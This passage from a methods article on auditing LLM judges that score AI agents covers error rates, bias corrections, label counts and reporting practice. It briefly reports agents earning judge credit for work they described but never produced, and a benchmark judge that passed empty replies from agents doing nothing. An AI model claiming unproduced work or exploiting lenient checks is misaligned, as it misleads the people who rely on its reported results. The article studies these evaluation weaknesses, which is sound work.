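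A developer can avoid the problem by labelling runs from both versions. Li recommends choosing tasks at random, labelling each version's run on every chosen task, and applying PPI++ to the differences. The audit then includes the new version's own runs, so the method accounts for the judge's errors on them.

The judge saves little labelling work in such a comparison. With 80 labelled tasks, the labels alone gave intervals averaging 14.9 points in total width, and PPI++ narrowed them by 5%, to 14.2. The original form of prediction-powered inference, with its fixed weight of 1, gave wider intervals than the labels alone, averaging 19.8 points.

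The saving is small because two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, and only tasks with different outcomes show which version is better. On the coding tasks, the correlation between the judged difference and the true difference was typically 0.21, compared with 0.31 between a single verdict and its label. Li estimates that ideal use of the verdicts would make 80 labelled tasks as informative as about 87 labelled tasks without them.

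Detecting a small difference between two versions of an agent takes many labels, with or without a judge. In Li's example, the versions' outcomes differ on 25% of tasks and their success rates differ by five points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in performance on future tasks, a developer would need labels on about 778 tasks, or 613 with a judge whose verdicts are more informative (at a correlation of 0.46) than those in the coding study. Both numbers exceed the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

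For a score or release decision about code, tests can supply the labels, and running them on every task may be cheaper than running a judge. Using a judge saves more when a person has to spend time on each label.

### Can old labels still be useful?

Fiedler found the same problem in models that answer exam questions. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a question set with known correct answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows the gap estimated with Mistral Large as the judge. Positive numbers favour Gemma.

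| Method | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made a wrong estimate much worse, and the interval still excluded zero. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to use. PPI++ gave the correct direction for the gap, but its interval also missed the true value. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and Fiedler advises treating any estimate from such a judge with caution.

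Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero before sharing error rates between models. This check is a useful warning, but passing it is not enough to justify sharing. In mathematics, the difference in J was compatible with zero, yet shared rates gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points when the two models were practically equal. J also stays the same when TPR and FPR change by the same amount. If TPR rises from 90% to 95% and FPR from 40% to 45%, J is still 0.50, but δ is 0.05 and the corrected score is ten points too high. A developer should therefore compare TPR and FPR separately.

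Li describes two other 2026 studies that bear on reusing labels. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei studied customer-service agents on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. When two agents were close, using a judge to decide which to release led to promoting the lower-scoring one, and recalibrating the judge on one agent did not carry over to another. This agrees with Li's results on a related benchmark.

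In *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, Zhou and colleagues propose ANCHOR, a method that carries a judge's calibration over to new models by accounting for observed features. Lee and colleagues suggest a simple version of the same idea. If the judge's errors depend on a feature such as length, a developer can measure the error rates separately for short and long responses, correct each group's score, and average the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also proposes a method that lets error rates vary between groups of outputs.

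To see how this could work, suppose that in the earlier example the judge passes 30% of failed short runs and 50% of failed long ones. Half of the old version's runs are short and half are long, and both kinds succeed equally often, so the judge's overall FPR is 40%. The new version produces only long runs, which raises the FPR to 50% and the judged success rate to 70%. Correcting with the old version's overall rates gives 60%, as before. Correcting with the rates for long runs, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 50%, gives (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.40 = 50%, which is correct.

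This works only if the developer knows which feature matters and has enough old labels for each group. In the τ-bench comparison, the feature was whether the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same turn, and Li identified it only after reading the conversations and the judge's explanations. Even with sensible features, the developer needs some labels from the new version to check whether the old error rates apply to its runs.

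## What should be reported when a judge decides the result?

A judged success rate doesn't show how many of the passes are false. To find out, somebody has to label a sample of the agent's runs, and Lee and colleagues stress that no correction works without these labels. A report on such an audit should let readers work out how many runs the judge wrongly passed, how many it wrongly failed, which runs those were, and how uncertain the figures are.

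### A model report

Suppose a developer audits 200 randomly chosen runs of one agent, each on a different task. According to the reference labels, 90 runs succeeded and 110 failed. The judge passes 33 of the failed runs and rejects 9 of the successful ones.

| Line | Figure | Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs: passed / rejected | 81 / 9 | counted | |
| Failed runs: passed / rejected | 33 / 77 | counted | |
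| TPR | 90% | 81 / 90 | 82% to 95% |
| TNR | 70% | 77 / 110 | 61% to 78% |
| Success rate | 45% | 90 / 200 | 38% to 52% |
| Judged rate | 57% | 114 / 200 | 50% to 64% |
| Bias | +12 points | (33 − 9) / 200 | +6 to +18 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 158 / 200 | 73% to 84% |
| dSkew | 0.07 | (a − b)² / (e − 2ab) | |

The interval for bias uses the standard error given earlier. The others are Wilson intervals, which always stay between 0% and 100%, unlike those from the simple plus-or-minus formula. Li also uses Wilson intervals for the error rates of individual agents.

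The judge rejects one in ten successful runs and passes three in ten failed runs, which raises the agent's score from 45% to 57%. The interval for the bias excludes zero, so the judge is lenient on this agent's runs, but the true bias could be anywhere from 6 to 18 points.

The dSkew of 0.07 looks small, yet false passes outnumber false fails by almost four to one.

### Which figures come first

The four counts should come first, because a reader can calculate every other figure from them. Accuracy is much less informative. For example, an accuracy of 79% on 200 runs means the judge made 42 errors. Even if the reader also knows that the success rate is 45%, the judge could have passed anywhere from 24% of the runs (if all 42 errors were false fails) to 66% (if all were false passes).

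The second thing to report is the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR), each with its interval. TPR measures the judge's accuracy on successes and TNR its accuracy on failures, so a reader can use them to estimate how the judge would score an agent with a different success rate, provided the error rates stay the same.

The third item to report is signed bias, always with the agent's success rate, because bias changes with that rate even when the judge's error rates stay the same. This judge's bias would be +22 points for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time and −6 points for one that succeeds 90% of the time.

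dSkew comes last, never alone and always with its formula, since for yes-or-no verdicts it adds nothing to accuracy and bias.

If the judge uses more than two labels, the developer should publish how many successful and how many failed runs received each label. Readers can then see the effect of a different cut-off, such as counting "partial success" as a pass. The correction that Lee and colleagues propose also extends to several categories, and it needs a full table of these counts.

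The counts don't show whether the 33 false passes came from 33 tasks or from five. If the developer had used several runs per task, the intervals in the model report would be too narrow. A file with one row per run, listing the task, agent, label and verdict, would let readers calculate correct intervals.

### What must accompany the figures

An error rate belongs to a whole set-up and not to a model's name. The report should therefore state the following:

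| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Judge model, exact version and dates of the verdicts | The provider may change the model |
| Full prompt | The criteria define what counts as success |
| Scale and cut-off | They decide which doubtful runs pass |
| What the judge could see | Missing evidence can hide a failure |
| Source of the labels, and how often annotators agreed | Wrong labels shift the measured bias |
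| How the developer chose the audited runs | A non-random sample needs weights |
| Number and treatment of unreadable, missing and "unsure" answers | Each rule moves the bias in its own direction |
| Separate figures for each agent | A judge may be more lenient with one agent |

A report should say when the judge was used, because a provider may change a model without changing its name. Li sent 100 coding patches to the same three judges a second time with the same prompt, and between 86% and 91% of the new verdicts matched the old ones. Li can't say how much of the difference came from random variation and how much from changes by the providers. A developer can watch for such changes by regularly giving the judge a fixed set of labelled runs. This check would miss new errors caused by changes in the agent's work, so it doesn't replace an audit of the current agent.

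What the judge sees can affect the direction of its errors. *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow written procedures. During development, its judge gave agents credit for work they described but never produced. The researchers then stopped showing the judge the record of the run when the question was only about the finished file.

How unreadable answers are counted can change the bias noticeably. Suppose four of the nine false fails in the model report were answers that the developer's software couldn't read and counted as failures. Leaving them out would raise the TPR from 90% to 94% and the bias from 12 points to 14. When an answer was unreadable, Li asked the judge once more, counted a second unreadable answer as a rejection, and checked whether leaving such answers out changed the results. Requests that returned no answer stayed missing. These gaps may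 not be random, since one judge's first 15 failed requests all concerned the same nine issues.

Li left out web-agent runs that expert annotators had marked "unsure". This is reasonable, but it probably makes a judge look more reliable than it is, because runs that are hard for experts are often hard for models too. A report should give the number of runs left out for this reason.

### How many runs to label

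The precision of the TNR depends on the number of failed runs in the audit, not on the total:

failed runs needed = 1.96² × TNR × (1 − TNR) / margin²

Estimating a TNR of 80% to within 5 points takes about 246 failed runs (3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05²). The developer doesn't know in advance which runs failed, so the size of a random audit depends on how often the agent fails.

| Agent's success rate | Random runs to label for 246 failures |
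|---|---|
| 20% | 308 |
| 45% | 448 |
| 78% | 1,119 |
| 90% | 2,460 |

Strong agents leave few failed runs from which to estimate a judge's true negative rate (TNR). In Li's coding study, the weakest agent solved 20% of 250 issues and left 200 failed patches, while the strongest solved 77.6% and left 56. With a TNR of 80%, the confidence interval would be about 5.5 points on either side for the weakest agent and 10.5 for the strongest. Judges also passed a larger share of the strong agents' failed patches, so the error rate is least certain for the agents that judges treat more leniently.

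The strongest agent would produce only about 112 failures on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Repeated attempts at the same issues would add more failures, but these would be less informative than failures on new issues.

Estimating bias takes fewer labels, because every run in the audit contributes to the estimate. With the error rates in the model report, about 300 random runs would be enough to estimate the bias to within 5 points.

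For audits that compare two versions of an agent using PPI++, a method that combines labels with the judge's verdicts, Li treats 40 labelled tasks as a rough minimum. In simulated audits of coding tasks, intervals that should have contained the true difference 95% of the time did so 89.5% of the time with 20 tasks and 94.4% of the time with 160.

The developer also has to say whether the claim covers only the benchmark's tasks or also future ones. In Li's example of two versions five points apart, establishing the difference on a fixed set of 500 tasks would take about 305 labelled tasks, or 276 if a judge is also used. Each is less than half the corresponding number given earlier for future tasks.

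### Finding failures without distorting the bias

Labelling more of the runs that the judge rejected does little to improve the estimate of the TNR, because the failures among them are all ones that the judge caught. Suppose an agent succeeds on 1,800 of 2,000 runs, and the judge has the TPR and TNR from the model report. The judge rejects 320 runs, 140 of them real failures. The 60 failures it missed are among the 1,680 runs it passed, about one run in 28. An audit of 100 passed and 100 rejected runs, correctly weighted, would estimate the TNR to within about 22 percentage points. A random audit of 200 runs would do slightly better, at about 20 points.

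Sampling is more useful when it is based on something that predicts failure without involving the judge, such as whether earlier agents failed the task. For example, the developer could split the same 2,000 runs into those on hard tasks and those on easy tasks, then label 200 of them, mostly from the hard tasks.

| | All runs | Failures | Runs labelled | Expected failures among them | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
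| Hard tasks | 500 | 150 | 140 | 42 | +2.0 points |
| Easy tasks | 1,500 | 50 | 60 | 2 | −8.7 points |

The audit now contains about 44 failures, compared with 20 in a random sample. But a simple average over the 200 labelled runs would give a bias of −1.2 points, because failures are far more common in the sample than in ordinary use. The developer has to weight each group by its share of all runs:

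bias = 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.75 × (−8.7) = −6.0 points

This is the correct figure for the 2,000 runs. The extra failures widen the interval for the bias from 4.7 points on either side to 6.2, because the audit contains few easy tasks and each counts for more.

Pooling the 44 failures to calculate the true negative rate (TNR) is correct only if the judge catches the same share of failures on hard and easy tasks. The shares differed in Li's coding study, so a report should give the two rates separately or weight them.

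Targeted sampling doesn't always help. When Li labelled a larger share of the tasks on which the judge gave two versions different verdicts, intervals from 80 tasks averaged 15.0 points in total width. Labels on random tasks gave an average of 14.9 points without using the judge. A random sample is the better default, and a report that uses any other kind of sample should state the groups, their sizes and the weights.

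### Matching the headline to the decision

The counts are appropriate however the verdicts are used, but which figure should go in the abstract or summary table depends on what the judge decides.

| Use of the verdicts | Headline figure | In the model report |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | Judged rate beside the success rate | 57% against 45%, a bias of +12 points |
| Filter for training data | Precision | 71% (62% to 79%) |
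| Feedback to the agent | TNR and FNR | Catches 70% of failures, rejects 10% of successes |
| Ranking several runs | Youden index | 0.60 |
| Release of a new version | Labelled difference between the versions | Missing, because only one version has labels |

Suppose the developer in the last row releases a new version and the judge passes 63% of its runs, six points more than before. A rise in the judge's FPR from 30% to 41% could explain the whole gain, even if the agent hadn't improved. The usual interval for the judged gain covers only random variation in the verdicts, not a change in the FPR. Running the judge on more tasks would narrow the interval, but it still wouldn't account for such a change.

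Li found that the judge-only 95% intervals contained the difference measured by the tests in 80% of 60 comparisons on the coding tasks. For the customer-service agents, the figures were 75% on airline tasks and 50% on retail tasks.

Agreement between several judges doesn't make their result reliable. All three coding judges rated Claude Opus 4.5 as an improvement on Claude Opus 4, by 10 to 16 points. The tests showed a gain of 4.0 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +8.9. The improvement may well have been real, but 250 issues were too few to establish it.

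A developer should therefore call a judge-only comparison inconclusive in any of these cases:

- Nobody has labelled runs from both versions.
- The interval for the labelled difference includes zero, whatever the judge's own interval shows.
- The answer changes with a reasonable choice about unreadable verdicts, excluded runs or disputed labels.

When Li left out empty patches and one unreadable verdict, the judge and the tests led to different release decisions in 13 of 60 comparisons, up from 11.

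An "inconclusive" result doesn't mean that the versions are equally good. A judged gain is still a sensible reason to use labels on a comparison, and Li recommends using judges to choose which comparisons to audit. Even a large judged gap isn't safe to act on alone, since one judge in the customer-service study put the weaker agent almost 18 points ahead.

### What guidance asks for and what benchmarks disclose

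*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed published checklist. For benchmarks that use a model judge, the checklist calls for evidence of the judge's accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with people, and for a judge that can resist attempts to trick it. Its reporting section adds measures of statistical significance, evidence of how much any unavoidable flaws affect the results, and comparisons with simple baselines.

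These requirements are useful, but a report can meet all of them without giving the direction of the judge's errors. Suppose the judge in the model report had made nine false passes and 33 false fails. Its accuracy would still be 79%, and its kappa would be 0.57 instead of 0.59. The same evidence could satisfy the checklist for either version of the judge, although the original would give the agent a score of 57% and the other would give it 33%.

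Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. None met every reporting criterion, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. WebArena used a model judge for some tasks without any published check of the judge's accuracy or consistency. On tasks whose correct answer was "N/A", the judge accepted an empty reply, so an agent that did nothing could pass.

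A developer can also give the judge runs from an agent that does nothing and report how many it passes. These runs need no labeling if every task requires some action, because all of them are failures. The test catches only gross faults in the judge, though, because an empty run is much easier to reject than a plausible failure.

The ten benchmarks date from before April 2025. Four papers from 2026 show a mixture of practices:

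| Paper | Published check | Does it show the direction of the judge's errors? |
|---|---|---|
| *CUA-Universe* | Human labels on 480 accepted and 480 rejected runs | Yes, with errors counted in both groups |
| *SkillTV-Bench* | Precision, recall and accuracy on 203 runs | Yes, after some calculation |
| *OpenComputer* | Agreement with human labels on 120 runs | No |
| *SKILL-USE* | Agreement between annotators, and repeated scoring | No |

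*SkillTV-Bench* exists to test judges, so its detail is no surprise, and four papers can't establish how common each practice is.

*SKILL-USE* is a useful example because it is careful in most other respects. It names the judge (GPT-5.4), prints the prompt, states what evidence the judge sees, and uses coded checks where possible. The judge answers yes or no on one requirement at a time. It decides each item twice, and a third verdict settles any disagreement.

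Its human audit covered one task for each of 79 skills. On 100 items that all five annotators marked, their pairwise agreement was 86%, with a kappa of 0.65. These figures measure how much people agree with one another about the requirements, not how much the judge agrees with them. The researchers also had the judge score 83 runs three times each. The repeatability of the overall score was 0.53, where 1 is perfect, although the ranking of the agents hardly changed. Repeated scoring can't reveal leniency, because a judge that wrongly passes the same run three times is still consistent.

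El Filali and Bedar argue that outsiders should be able to audit thresholds and grading rules, because these are part of the evidence that a system complies with the law. They point out that the EU's AI Act requires evaluation with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols but doesn't define them, and that the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, calls for documented metrics without specifying which would be enough.

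The simplest improvement would be to report the four counts for each agent alongside the evidence that Zhu and colleagues ask for. This would take one small table and no extra labelling, because anyone who has measured a judge's accuracy against labels already has the counts.
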